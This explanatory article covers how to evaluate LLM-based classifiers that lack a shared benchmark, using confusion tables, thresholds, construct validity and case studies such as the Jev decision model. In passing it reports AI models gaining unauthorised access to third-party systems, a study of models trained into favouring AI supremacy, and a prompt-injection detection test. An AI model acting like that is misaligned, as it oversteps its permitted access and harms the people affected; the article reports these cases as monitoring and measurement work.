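# Evaluating LLM-based classifiers when no standard benchmark exists

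## What is an LLM-based classifier, and what does a test score say about it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or support requests into billing, delivery and returns. For decades, building one usually meant collecting thousands of examples, paying people to label them and training a model on the labeled examples. An LLM-based classifier makes this work optional because it uses a large language model (LLM) that has already learned from very large amounts of text. A developer can describe the categories in ordinary words, paste in the item to sort and ask the model which category applies.

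Such a description takes minutes to write, and people write them for tasks that no public benchmark covers. They then test the classifier on a few hundred examples of their own and report a percentage, such as "92.5% accurate". Whether that figure is trustworthy depends on how they built the classifier and the test.

### The parts of a classifier

Every LLM-based classifier has an input, a definition of the category, a set of permitted answers and a rule that turns the answer into a label. One prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of the labels that language models give to online comments, has all four. The input is a reply in an online chat, with the earlier message for context. A one-sentence definition rules out hate, harassment, threats, sexual explicitness, offensive language and encouragement of anything harmful or unsafe. The model must answer with one letter, from A ("Definitely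 not OK") to D ("Definitely OK"), and a reply counts as flagged if the letter is A or B. If only A counted as flagged, the same model and prompt would make a more lenient classifier, with a different score.

That last rule can affect the results considerably. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines how models behave after training has rewarded them for misbehaving. A Claude model reads each answer, tags it with a type of problem and marks how open the problem is. Fixed rules then sort the answers using those labels. For example, an answer that openly favours AI supremacy is "egregious", while one that makes an open claim about AI capabilities is only "subtle". The rate of egregious answers therefore depends on the model that reads them, its prompt and the sorting rules.

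For a while, it was hard to get a chat model to return only a label. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, asked four models to do this. All four sometimes added explanations, some open models in as many as 10% of cases, and the researchers scored those answers as errors. Their accuracy figures therefore reflect both wrong labels and badly formatted answers. A common remedy now is the forced tool call, which makes the model fill in named fields instead of writing freely. *It's Just a Small Weapon* collects its verdicts this way.

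A chat model can also supply a probability for each answer. Before it writes anything, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, gave each permitted answer a one-token code, such as Yes and No, read off the probabilities of the codes alone and rescaled them to add up to 1:

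P(answer k) = q(k) / [q(1) + q(2) + … + q(K)]

Here q(k) is the model's raw probability for the code of answer k, and K is the number of permitted answers. If Yes has a raw probability of 0.60 and No has 0.39, the classifier reports 0.60 / 0.99, or about 0.61, for Yes. Rescaling discarded very little probability for the two open-weight models in the study (models whose parameters anyone can download), which put a median of 0.997 and 1.000 of their probability on the permitted codes.

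### Prompted, fine-tuned and typed

LLM-based classifiers come in three forms. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions two, saying the company's enforcement systems run on "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models".

A prompted classifier is a general chat model with the category definition in its instructions, so anyone who can edit the instructions can quickly change the policy. A fine-tuned classifier is a model trained further on labelled examples of one policy. Its definition is partly contained in those examples, so changing the policy may require new labels and more training. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods of scoring harmful output, makes the same distinction between prompt-based judges and trained harmfulness classifiers.

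Trained classifiers used to be clearly more accurate than prompted LLMs. Across 32 datasets in eight languages, Vajjala and Shimangaud found that a simple classifier trained on the full human-labelled data beat a prompted GPT-4 on three of four tasks, all but sentiment. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the open models in that comparison were small, so the ranking is now mostly out of date. Training and prompting still differ in what they need before they can start.

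The two can also work together. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for eight behaviours in chatbot responses that may raise the risk of psychological harm. They trained small classifiers on a synthetic corpus of 47,062 responses and combined them with an LLM judge in a cascade. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the cascade needed 97.1% fewer judge calls than sending everything to the judge.

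The third form, the typed decision model, has been available only since September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released Jev. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a developer sends the model a "state" (the material to judge) and typed questions, and it returns values that software can use directly instead of text. For a Choice question, the model picks from a list of options. For a Score question, it places the state on a rubric, and for a "Noul" question, it returns the probability that a statement is true. It evaluates each question in a request separately.

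Jev cannot return an answer outside the permitted set, but it can pick the wrong one inside it, so the founder's claim in the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), that the model "can't" hallucinate is true only in a narrow sense. Deußer and colleagues ran Jev on 37 public datasets, and its accuracy on a six-way emotion task was 58.5%. It outscored the open-weight chat model Qwen3.8-27B on 27 of the datasets, but the two models' confidence intervals overlapped on all but 11 of those. The three forms can all be tested in the same way. Each takes an input and returns a label or a probability, which the tester compares with an answer believed to be right.

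### What people use them for

One large application is monitoring for misuse. At Anthropic, Claude now gives a first assessment of its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each response, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude returns these fields: whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

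Companies also use LLM-based classifiers for sorting. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model for closer review.

AI safety researchers use classifiers to count how often a model deceives, manipulates or breaks out of its limits. A language model reads the transcripts because there can be thousands or millions of them. In Anthropic's Insights tool, Claude answers a fixed list of researchers' questions about each sampled conversation, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user, and the tool tallies the multiple-choice answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses severity ratings by Claude models to look for signs in real conversations that the assistant may be disempowering the user. The researchers checked the ratings against human labels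 on 50 conversations, which gave 350 ratings to compare.

LLM-based classifiers can be used on very large datasets. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This result is reassuring to the extent that neither stage misses much. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that they don't, but four cases are too few for a strong test.

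### The two-by-two table

Suppose a developer has built a classifier that flags conversations in which the user seeks help with fraud. The developer tests it on an ad hoc test set, meaning a set of labelled examples made for this one classifier, without the history and scrutiny of a shared benchmark. The set contains 200 conversations in which the user seeks help with fraud (the positives) and 200 in which the user does not (the negatives). Each conversation has a reference label, the label that counts as correct in the test, whoever or whatever supplied it. The classifier flags 180 of the positives and 10 of the negatives.

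| | Reference label: fraud | Reference label: not fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 190 | 210 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

All the basic measures come from these cells.

| Measure | What it divides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | flagged positives by all positives | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| Specificity | unflagged negatives by all negatives | 190 / 200 = 95% |
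| Precision | flagged positives by everything flagged | 180 / 190 = 94.7% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions by all decisions | 370 / 400 = 92.5% |
| Prevalence | all positives by all inputs | 200 / 400 = 50% |

Many papers also report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 92.3% here. Others report the false-positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity, or 5% here.

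The prevalence of 50% is the developer's own doing. Nobody found that half of all users want help with fraud; the developer chose to collect 200 of each. That choice feeds straight into the accuracy, which is an average of recall and specificity with prevalence as the weight:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With equal weights this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 95% = 92.5%. Precision also depends on the mix, and would be far lower on real traffic if fraud is rare there.

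A classifier can have high accuracy without finding any of the cases it is meant to detect. One of the datasets that Deußer and colleagues used to test classifiers consists of clauses from German consumer contracts, 4.9% of which are legally void. Qwen3.8-27B, with its cut-off at a probability of 0.5, classified none of them as void, so its accuracy was about 95% and its recall was zero.

Even without such an extreme mix, accuracy doesn't show which kind of error is more common. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used a language model to label responses from the companion app Replika as harmful or harmless. The researchers then labelled 250 exchanges by hand and found that the model was 86.8% accurate, which means it disagreed with them on 33. The study undercounts harm if most of those 33 are harmful responses labelled harmless, and overcounts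 it if most are harmless ones labelled harmful.

Precision is easier to check than recall, because a person only has to read what the classifier flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which Claude Sonnet 5 searched contractors' messages for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, meaning staged attacks that test a system's defences. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Measuring recall also requires knowing about positives the classifier missed, which can't be found by reading the flagged transcripts.

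Sometimes the reference label comes from later events. Before it switched to Jev, Jack & Jill ran Jev and its previous model on the same candidates for 150 roles. AI Engineer reports that Jev's shortlists included 94.6% of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for the older model, a difference that was not statistically significant. These are recall figures, with the managers' requests as the reference label. In other cases the reference label comes from another classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is a rate of agreement with the stronger classifier, and it equals recall on harmful conversations only if that classifier is right.

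A classifier that returns probabilities also needs a threshold, the probability above which it flags an item. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same while specificity falls or stays the same. Deußer and colleagues give a case where the threshold caused most of the errors. On a set of 116 prompts, some containing injected instructions meant to hijack a model, Jev at a threshold of 0.5 had perfect precision but a recall of only 50%. Yet it gave a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time. Most of the missed attacks therefore scored above nearly all the harmless prompts, and a lower threshold would have caught them with few false alarms. If the fraud classifier returns probabilities, its 90% recall and 95% specificity also belong to one threshold, and another threshold could give a different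 pair.

### What "92.5%" takes for granted

Taken literally, 92.5% records that the classifier's output matched the reference label on 370 conversations out of 400. A developer who tells a customer that the classifier "is 92.5% accurate" means something broader, and relies on four assumptions:

1. The definition is right: the category that the test measures is the one the developer actually cares about.
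2. The labels are right: the 200 positives do seek help with fraud, and the 200 negatives do not.
3. The sample resembles the data that the classifier will meet in use.
4. Nobody tuned anything on the test, whether the prompt, the threshold or the choice of model.

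## Why are these classifiers in use before there is a benchmark for them?

A shared benchmark helps a developer with some of these assumptions, because other people have already debated its definitions, found some of its wrong labels and published scores for other models. Most LLM-based classifiers have no such benchmark, mainly because of how people now build them.

### Every prompt defines its own task

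A benchmark is worth making when many people have the same problem. Sorting film reviews into positive and negative is one such problem, and public test sets for it have existed for years. The prompt for an LLM-based classifier usually describes a narrower task, specific to one company or research project.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on an independent site that tests Jev, gives an example. A customer complains that a third payout has bounced with an error code and that two contractors need their money by Friday. The task is to choose which team should handle the ticket. The prompt describes the billing team as responsible for payouts and the technical team as responsible for error messages, so the ticket fits both. Jev gave billing a probability of 0.97, and the chat model Gemini 3.8 Flash also chose billing. Whether they were right depends on the company. If its payout errors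 are mostly software faults, it may want engineers to see the ticket first, and no public test of ticket routing can show which team that company would prefer.

Researchers have the same difficulty. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) argue in *Validating LLMs in social science* that researchers build a new measuring instrument each time they prompt a model. In 29 of the 50 uses of LLMs they examined, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt asked only whether a post was offensive. Many public datasets contain posts labelled as offensive or not, but nobody can tell which of them matches a concept the researchers never defined.

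### Labelled data no longer come with the classifier

A developer who had 5,000 labelled examples for training a classifier might train on 4,000 and test on the other 1,000, so the test set took almost no extra work. With a prompted classifier, the developer has to start collecting labelled examples for a test when the classifier already seems to work.

Desai and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. Some of the researchers they studied checked an LLM's labels against those of another program. They tested that program on their own task in all seven cases (from four papers) where they had trained or adapted it themselves, but skipped the test in six of the eight where they used a ready-made tool such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists. These numbers are tiny, and people who build their own tools may be more careful. But the pattern is what one would expect if people test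 a classifier mainly when they already have labelled data.

Labelling also costs far more relative to everything else than it used to. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, the developer paddo (2026) describes a product that compares a retailer's prices with competitors' prices. Its matching software had left 9,081 doubtful pairs of listings for human review, which nobody was going to do. Jev judged all of them in 13 minutes for $0.32, after an evening's work on about 150 lines of code.

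The developer then read 50 of the verdicts. If each took 30 seconds and the work cost $20 an hour, those 50 labels would cost about $8, or 26 times as much as running the classifier on the whole queue. Labeling a test set of 400 pairs would take more than three hours and cost about $67.

By paddo's reading, 48 of Jev's 50 verdicts were right. Jev had confirmed 20 pairs as matches, rejected 20 and abstained on 10. All the rejections were right, but two confirmations were arguable, and two of the abstentions should have been rejections. The figure of 48 must therefore leave out either the arguable confirmations or the mistaken abstentions, because counting both as mistakes would give 46. In the post, paddo warns that one person's reading is not ground truth. Nothing in the product acts on Jev's verdicts yet, and an audit of other matches should supply proper labels over the coming months.

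This classifier exists only because of the low price. The design had included such a step since June, but paddo had put it off because a frontier model seemed too expensive. Cheap models make it worthwhile to automate decisions too small to justify a labelling project, so more classifiers are built without a test set.

### Private inputs and public answers

Companies often can't publish the test sets they make, even though doing so could help other companies. Anthropic's misuse monitors process users' conversations, and Jack & Jill's classifier processes job candidates' records. Neither company could publish this material with labels without exposing the people in it.

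Publishing a test set also makes it less useful over time. Language models learn from text on the web, and a model trained on the test questions and answers can score well without being able to do the task. Researchers call this contamination. If a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can only look for indirect signs of it, as Deußer and colleagues had to do with Jev.

### How often researchers run a test of their own

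The lack of a benchmark would matter less if people reliably made a good test for each new classifier. Desai and colleagues checked whether social scientists do. They collected 2,143 papers from eight flagship social science journals, published between 2022 and late 2025, and kept the 27 in which researchers prompted an LLM to produce a quantitative measure of a social concept. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled data in 47 of them and played the part of survey respondents in the other three.

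For eight of the 50 tasks, the papers report no validation. Five of those eight supplied measurements for a paper's main analysis. In another case, the researchers used a model to label headlines for four concepts and validated only the labels for the concept most central to their question.

Researchers checked the other 42 tasks in some way, but for 28 of these they looked at only one aspect of validity (the next section explains the different kinds). Most often they compared the model's output with reference labels. These labels came from people for 30 tasks and from other software for 16, and some tasks had both. Some of the human-labelled samples were extremely small, including one of 50 posts out of 68,000. If a category made up 2% of all posts, a random sample of 50 would contain about one example of it.

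The study covers only what the papers report, and some researchers may have run checks they didn't write up. Still, the 27 papers are all those that met the criteria in those journals, and each had to satisfy editors and reviewers who could have asked for more checks. Nobody outside a company reviews its internal classifiers in this way. A company may see the consequences of its errors sooner, as Jack & Jill can when hiring managers choose whom to meet, but many classifiers produce no such feedback.

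### A model launched without public scores

Jev's vendor faced the same problem at launch. In the announcement, dated 14 September 2026, Almeida claims that Jev is about as intelligent as existing LLMs on quick, structured decisions, and roughly a hundred times faster and more efficient. Almeida invites readers to verify the speed, the price and the absence of badly formed answers. Users can do this in an afternoon because they don't need labelled examples, but they would need them to check the claim about intelligence.

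TypeSafe supported that claim with its own ad hoc test set. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), an audit of the first papers on such models, reports that TypeSafe published no results on public benchmarks. The company scored Jev on complete workflows, using the average answer of two frontier models as the reference. *TypedBench* (2026), a later benchmark paper, gives the same account, and paddo identifies the two models as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe discloses that it used model answers instead of human labels and that its own team wrote the workflows.

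Across four workflows, Jev averaged 67.8%, the same as Claude Sonnet 5, but cost $0.0004 per case compared with $0.1174 for Sonnet. Jev's best score was 76.0%, on customer service, and its worst was 61.8%, on invoice processing. A model called Sol had the highest average, 74.1%.

These percentages measure agreement with the two reference models. Jev disagreed with them about a third of the time, and the scores don't show how often Jev or the reference models were wrong. The cost comparison is more reliable than the accuracy comparison because it doesn't depend on the reference labels.

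Users adopted these classifiers without waiting for better evidence. Within five days of Jev's launch, people were exploring it in more than 3,000 public code repositories, by Botmonster Tech's count. Researchers were almost as quick. Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on typed decision models posted between 19 and 24 September, with uses as varied as coding crash reports, screening phone calls for scams and judging radiology reports. Several of these papers claim that Jev performs as well as the model it replaced. Tang and Zheng point out that scores on the tests behind such claims were often already so high that a better model could hardly stand out. In their reading, Jev's clearest advantages are speed and cost, and it still trails on harder tasks.

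### What outsiders built within weeks

JevBench was one of the first independent benchmarks. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) gives the results of version 1.2, which its makers scored on 20 September, less than a week after the launch. This version covers 21 systems, including chat models and several open imitations of Jev, and has 534 decisions: 72 easy, 96 standard, 146 that involve judging an answer, and 220 hard.

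Each system receives a mark out of 100 for intelligence, calibration (how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right), speed and cost. The four marks have equal weight, and the overall score is their geometric mean:

score = (intelligence × calibration × speed × cost)^(1/4)

For Jev this gives (90.4 × 82.7 × 83.3 × 52.0)^(1/4) = 75.4, the highest score in the ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest mark for intelligence, 96.8, but came 11th because it costs about six times as much as Jev per decision, which gave it a cost mark of 28.5. If cost were left out and the other three marks were weighted equally, Luna would beat Jev by about 88 to 85. Someone who makes a few hundred important decisions a month might well prefer that ranking, and the site lets visitors change the weights.

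The mark for intelligence is a weighted average of accuracy on four groups of decisions. Jev got 100% of the easy decisions right (14% of the mark), 99.0% of the standard ones (28%), 94.5% of the judging ones (28%) and 74.1% of the hard ones (30%). A user whose inputs resemble the hard group should therefore expect accuracy closer to 74% than to the overall 90%. Benchmark Heaven cautions that its results don't cover every application.

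Other outsiders compared Jev with products already on the market. Cyril and two colleagues at the software company Red Hat compared Jev-type models with the company's own safety filters in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (2026).

Deußer and colleagues ran a much larger test than JevBench. They used 37 public datasets covering more than 200 language varieties and seven kinds of task, from routing and moderation to scoring against a rubric. For each dataset they wrote one question template, tried it on 20 examples from outside the test data and then kept it fixed. The full run took 346,009 requests and a little over five hours. It cost less than $10 because other people had already labeled the data.

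Jev did best when a decision rested on the gist of a short text in a widely spoken language. It identified the language of a text with 99.6% accuracy and correctly answered 97.7% of the questions in the harder part of a school science test. It was weaker on less widely used languages, on fine distinctions between categories and on rubrics. In a set of 18 mostly African languages, it was 64.0% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma-4-E4B, the smaller of the two open-weight models in the study, scored below Jev on all 37 datasets.

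On MMLU, a large public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Jev answered the questions that need a lot of calculation more accurately than the rest. Neither open-weight model showed this pattern. The result looked suspicious because, as Botmonster Tech notes, TypeSafe's own documentation says Jev can't do arithmetic. Jev may have seen the questions in training, or it may calculate better than TypeSafe thinks.

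Deußer and colleagues tested Jev for signs of memorisation. They ruled out a shallow kind, but could not rule out that Jev had memorised questions together with their answers. The MMLU score is therefore poor evidence of how Jev would do on new questions of the same type. Similar doubts apply in principle to the other datasets, since all are public and TypeSafe has not disclosed what it trained on.

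### Whether a bundle of public datasets is enough

One could argue that 37 datasets are a sufficient benchmark, because a model that does well on nearly all of them will probably do well on a given user's task too, even though none of them matches that task.

The results help a user decide which models are worth trying, and they show general weaknesses. For example, a company that handles complaints in Yoruba has good reason to be wary after reading them. The results also apply to other tasks better than a vendor's own figures do, because the researchers published every response and didn't choose tasks to make the model look good.

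But Jev's scores vary so much from one dataset to another that an average says little about the next task. The spread is wide even among datasets that all go by the name of sentiment analysis:

| Dataset | What Jev had to decide | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is this film review positive or negative? | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 96.4% |
| Financial PhraseBank | Is this financial statement positive, negative or neutral? | 73.0% |
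| SST-5 | Where does this sentence from a film review fall on a five-point scale? | 57.9% |

SST-2 and SST-5 come from the same collection of sentences and differ mainly in how finely they divide the categories. Developers make this sort of choice when they write a prompt. A developer who knew only that Jev is "good at sentiment" could misjudge its performance by nearly 40 percentage points.

Accuracy also depends on the source of the data. One of the 37 datasets asks the same question, whether a document supports a claim, of examples from eleven sources. Jev's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) was 90.6% on one source and 59.8% on another, where guessing would score 50%. Even a user who finds a public dataset for the right task therefore doesn't know which of these figures to expect. For yes/no questions, the best threshold also differed between datasets.

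The public datasets do not cover some tasks at all. *VX-One* (2026) tested Jev and a similar model from Microsoft on 2,021 records of network traffic, without training either on such data, and found that their abilities did not transfer. The researchers had an interest in this outcome, because they were comparing the two models with their own system. But traffic records consist largely of numbers, which TypeSafe itself lists among Jev's weak points, so the result is plausible. *Jev-IDS* (2026), which uses Jev to detect network intrusions, concludes that Jev's accuracy and probabilities still need testing on the task at hand.

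The same is true of paddo's product listings. Perhaps the closest match among the 37 datasets is PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and Jev scored 85.0% on it. In paddo's queue, Jev classified 4,216 of the 9,081 pairs as different products from the same brand's range, such as a shampoo and the conditioner in the same kind of bottle. The prompt also includes a rule that a detail missing from one listing counts as unknown, not as a difference. The PAWS score doesn't measure how often Jev gets such pairs wrong or whether it follows that rule. The 50 pairs that paddo read by hand are a small test, but they come from the queue itself.

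## What makes a test set a valid measure of the task?

The 50 pairs that paddo read came from the right queue, but their value as a test also depends on what "the same product" means. A two-pack of shampoo and a single bottle could count as the same product or as different ones, and someone has to decide which before any label can be right. Social scientists use the term "construct" for the concept a test is meant to measure, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures that concept.

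### From concept to label

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe measurement in four levels, using a scheme that they adapt from work by Adcock and Collier in 2001. A researcher starts from a background concept, which is everything that people might mean by a term, and narrows it to an explicit definition. The researcher then builds instruments that apply the definition, such as annotation guidelines, and uses them to label particular items. Something can go missing at each step, as in this version of the fraud example:

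| Level | In the fraud example | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "help with fraud" | Nothing yet |
| Definition | "The user wants text or advice for obtaining money by deception" | Fraud for other gains, such as a visa |
| Instruments | Guidelines, two annotators, and a rule that one qualifying message makes the whole conversation positive | Requests late in long conversations, if the annotators skim |
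| Labelled items | 200 positives and 200 negatives | Insurance fraud, if nearly all the positives are phishing emails |

A classifier could score 100% on this test and still miss every request for forged visa documents. More careful annotators wouldn't help, because the definition doesn't cover those requests.

Wallach and colleagues recommend settling the definition before building anything, partly because more people can then critique it. A bank's fraud investigator can see that a one-sentence definition leaves out forged documents, but may not spot the same gap in a prompt and a scoring script. In Wallach and colleagues' own example, researchers might define text that demeans social groups through patterns such as comparing people to animals. A colleague could then point out that the list omits slurs, and people with disabilities could object that it omits calling them "inspirational".

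Benchmark makers often skip defining the concept they want to measure. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Neither defines a stereotype precisely enough to settle whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own views, which may conflict. This step is even easier to skip with an LLM-based classifier, because the model will return a label even when the prompt names the concept without defining it, as in many of the cases Desai and colleagues examined.

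### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can look up whether a conversation really seeks help with fraud, so the evidence that a test set measures this has to be indirect. Psychologists had the same problem with traits such as depression, and Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955 to address it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea to computer scientists, drawing on later work by Loevinger, Messick and others. It treats validity as a matter of degree and describes several kinds of evidence for it.

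A measure has face validity if it looks plausible. For example, the developer reads 20 of the positives and finds that they look like requests for help with fraud. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares this check to a test of a null hypothesis, because a bad result is a reason to reject the measure but a good result doesn't establish that it is valid.

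A test has content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing that doesn't. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes false arrests. For the fraud test, the developer could list the kinds of fraud that matter and count the positives of each kind. If there are only two fake invoices, the test provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier detects them.

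Convergent validity means agreement with other, well-validated measures of the same construct. The developer might compare the labels with the decisions of the company's fraud investigators. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. COMPAS scores, for instance, would probably agree with those of other tools that treat arrests as crimes. TypeSafe's own test of Jev has the same weakness because it uses two frontier models as the reference.

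Discriminant validity means that the measure doesn't track some other construct. Many US hospitals use models that predict treatment costs, as a stand-in for medical need, to choose patients for extra care. In a case that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, so the model was partly measuring access to care.

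The fraud test could have a similar problem. If the 200 negatives are about recipes, homework and code, a classifier that flags every mention of a scam will do well. Suppose the developer adds 100 conversations in which victims ask how someone tricked them, and the classifier flags 60. Its specificity is 95% on the original negatives but 40% on these, so it is partly detecting the topic of fraud. A common check for this sort of overlap is whether a tool predicts outcomes of a neighbouring construct equally well, but *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that this check has no principled threshold.

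A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something else that should be related to the construct. For example, accounts that the classifier flags should later attract more complaints from victims than other accounts. Jack & Jill compared its shortlists with hiring managers' later requests, which provides similar evidence. Jacobs and Wallach add two more kinds of validity, which concern whether the results support interesting hypotheses about the construct and what happens when people act on the measurements.

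Most people validate a classifier only by comparing its output with human labels. Wallach and colleagues call this "a single, very narrow definition of validity". In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) treat this comparison as a form of criterion validity, meaning agreement with an accepted standard. They point out that it assumes the human labels are valid. For example, if the annotators and the classifier both mistake victims' questions for requests for help, their agreement will be high even though both are wrong.

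Human labels are still important evidence, especially for specialist concepts. Psychologists use "negative core beliefs" to mean overgeneralised judgements about oneself, other people or the world, but a language model's training data probably contains the phrase mostly in informal writing. Anglin and colleagues tried over a thousand prompts with different definitions, instructions and examples. For a specialist concept, the best prompt raised agreement with human labels by as much as 65% over a poor one. For gratitude, which has an everyday meaning, the largest gain was 22%.

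### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Public benchmarks often lack this evidence too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 21.8% of the papers don't define what they measure. Of the definitions given, 47.8% are contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

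Of the benchmarks, 42.6% reuse material from earlier ones. In 12.3%, all the examples came from convenient sources, and in another 27.0%, some did. These choices can distort a test in ways that are hard to notice. For example, students take the AIME mathematics exam without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on them therefore doesn't measure how well it handles large numbers.

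Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers can't easily tell a small lead from noise. Just over half (53.4%) offer evidence of construct validity, and that figure includes some papers that merely suggest their design captures users' intentions better.

Bean and colleagues' own figures depend on judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The team also used an LLM-based classifier, GPT-4o mini, to cut 2,189 candidate papers to 522 before the experts read any. Its only test used 50 labelled papers, on which its F1 was 84%. Any benchmark it wrongly rejected is missing from the review.

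### Rules that only the annotators knew

Borrowed labels cause a particular problem for prompted classifiers. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the model in each of 24 published papers with Jev, keeping the paper's scoring and, as far as possible, its test data. Jev received the papers' label definitions but no labelled examples. One paper had no comparable test set, and the other 23 gave 46 English test sets, which now form the TDM-Gauntlet benchmark.

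Jev matched the published method on 12 of the 46, meaning that it scored higher or at most half a point lower. Once Šuppa and Kopčan allowed for chance, Jev was better on 8 sets and worse on 30, with 8 inconclusive. These examples show how widely the results vary (the metric differs from row to row):

| Task | Jev | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true or false? | 96.9 | 86.6 |
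| Which of 53 topics does this scientific abstract belong to? | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Is this piece of life advice safe? | 78.4 | 96.5 |
| Which of six kinds of implicit hate does this post express? | 41.9 | 60.0 |
| How good is this student essay? | 20.6 | 69.1 |

Jev's total of 12 matches out of 46 methods doesn't carry over to other tasks, because Šuppa and Kopčan picked the papers by hand, including 15 they expected to be hard. The total is more informative when split by whether the method had learned from the paper's own labels. Jev matched all 8 methods that had not, but only 4 of the 38 that had.

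A model trained on a paper's labels can pick up whatever the annotators did, including their unwritten habits. Šuppa and Kopčan call such a habit an annotation convention, meaning a rule that annotators followed when applying a label but that the label's name doesn't convey. They attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls to conventions, four to very large label sets, and one to the rounding of Jev's probabilities. They list the remaining 11 as "other or unclear".

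Their main example is a category of hate speech called "Incitement to Violence". Jev took the name literally and gave the label to 85 of 900 posts. The reference labels put 150 posts in this category, so Jev's recall was at most 57%. The annotators had also applied the label to posts that promote the supremacy of the writer's own group or praise hate groups. *Latent Hatred* (2021), which introduced the data, already includes "flaunting ingroup unity and power" in its definition of the category, but this rule apparently got lost when later researchers reused the labels.

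The evidence for the other 17 cases is uneven. A language model drafted the list of causes, and an author checked it and kept 27 of the 34. Only five of the 18 cases of conventions are marked as high-confidence. The criteria are also broad. For example, a case met them if the meaning of the labels depended on the dataset's guidelines, which is probably true of most datasets.

Šuppa and Kopčan also tested the explanation by checking whether stating the conventions raises scores. A search program had rewritten the questions for some of the tasks using 500 labelled examples, and many of the new versions spelled out a convention. The researchers took 65 sentences that stated conventions and added them to the original questions. This raised scores by 2.5 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.4), beyond the gain from correcting for how common each label is.

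It doesn't help very much, though. The full rewrite of the questions had gained 14.4 points, and deleting the 65 sentences reduced that gain by 1.3 points. That drop could be chance, and it was not clearly larger than the drop from deleting the same amount of other text. The largest statistically significant gains from adding conventions, 9.6 and 9.2 points, came on a dataset of opinions in tweets. On the hate speech data used for the main example, neither of the two versions tested showed a clear gain.

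A system may learn a convention from labelled examples even if no sentence states it. The rewritten questions fed into a small statistical model that the researchers had fitted to 400 labelled examples, so deleting a sentence didn't remove everything the system had learned about the rule. Jev may also ignore some of its input. Šuppa and Kopčan cite evidence that it sometimes follows an option's name instead of its definition.

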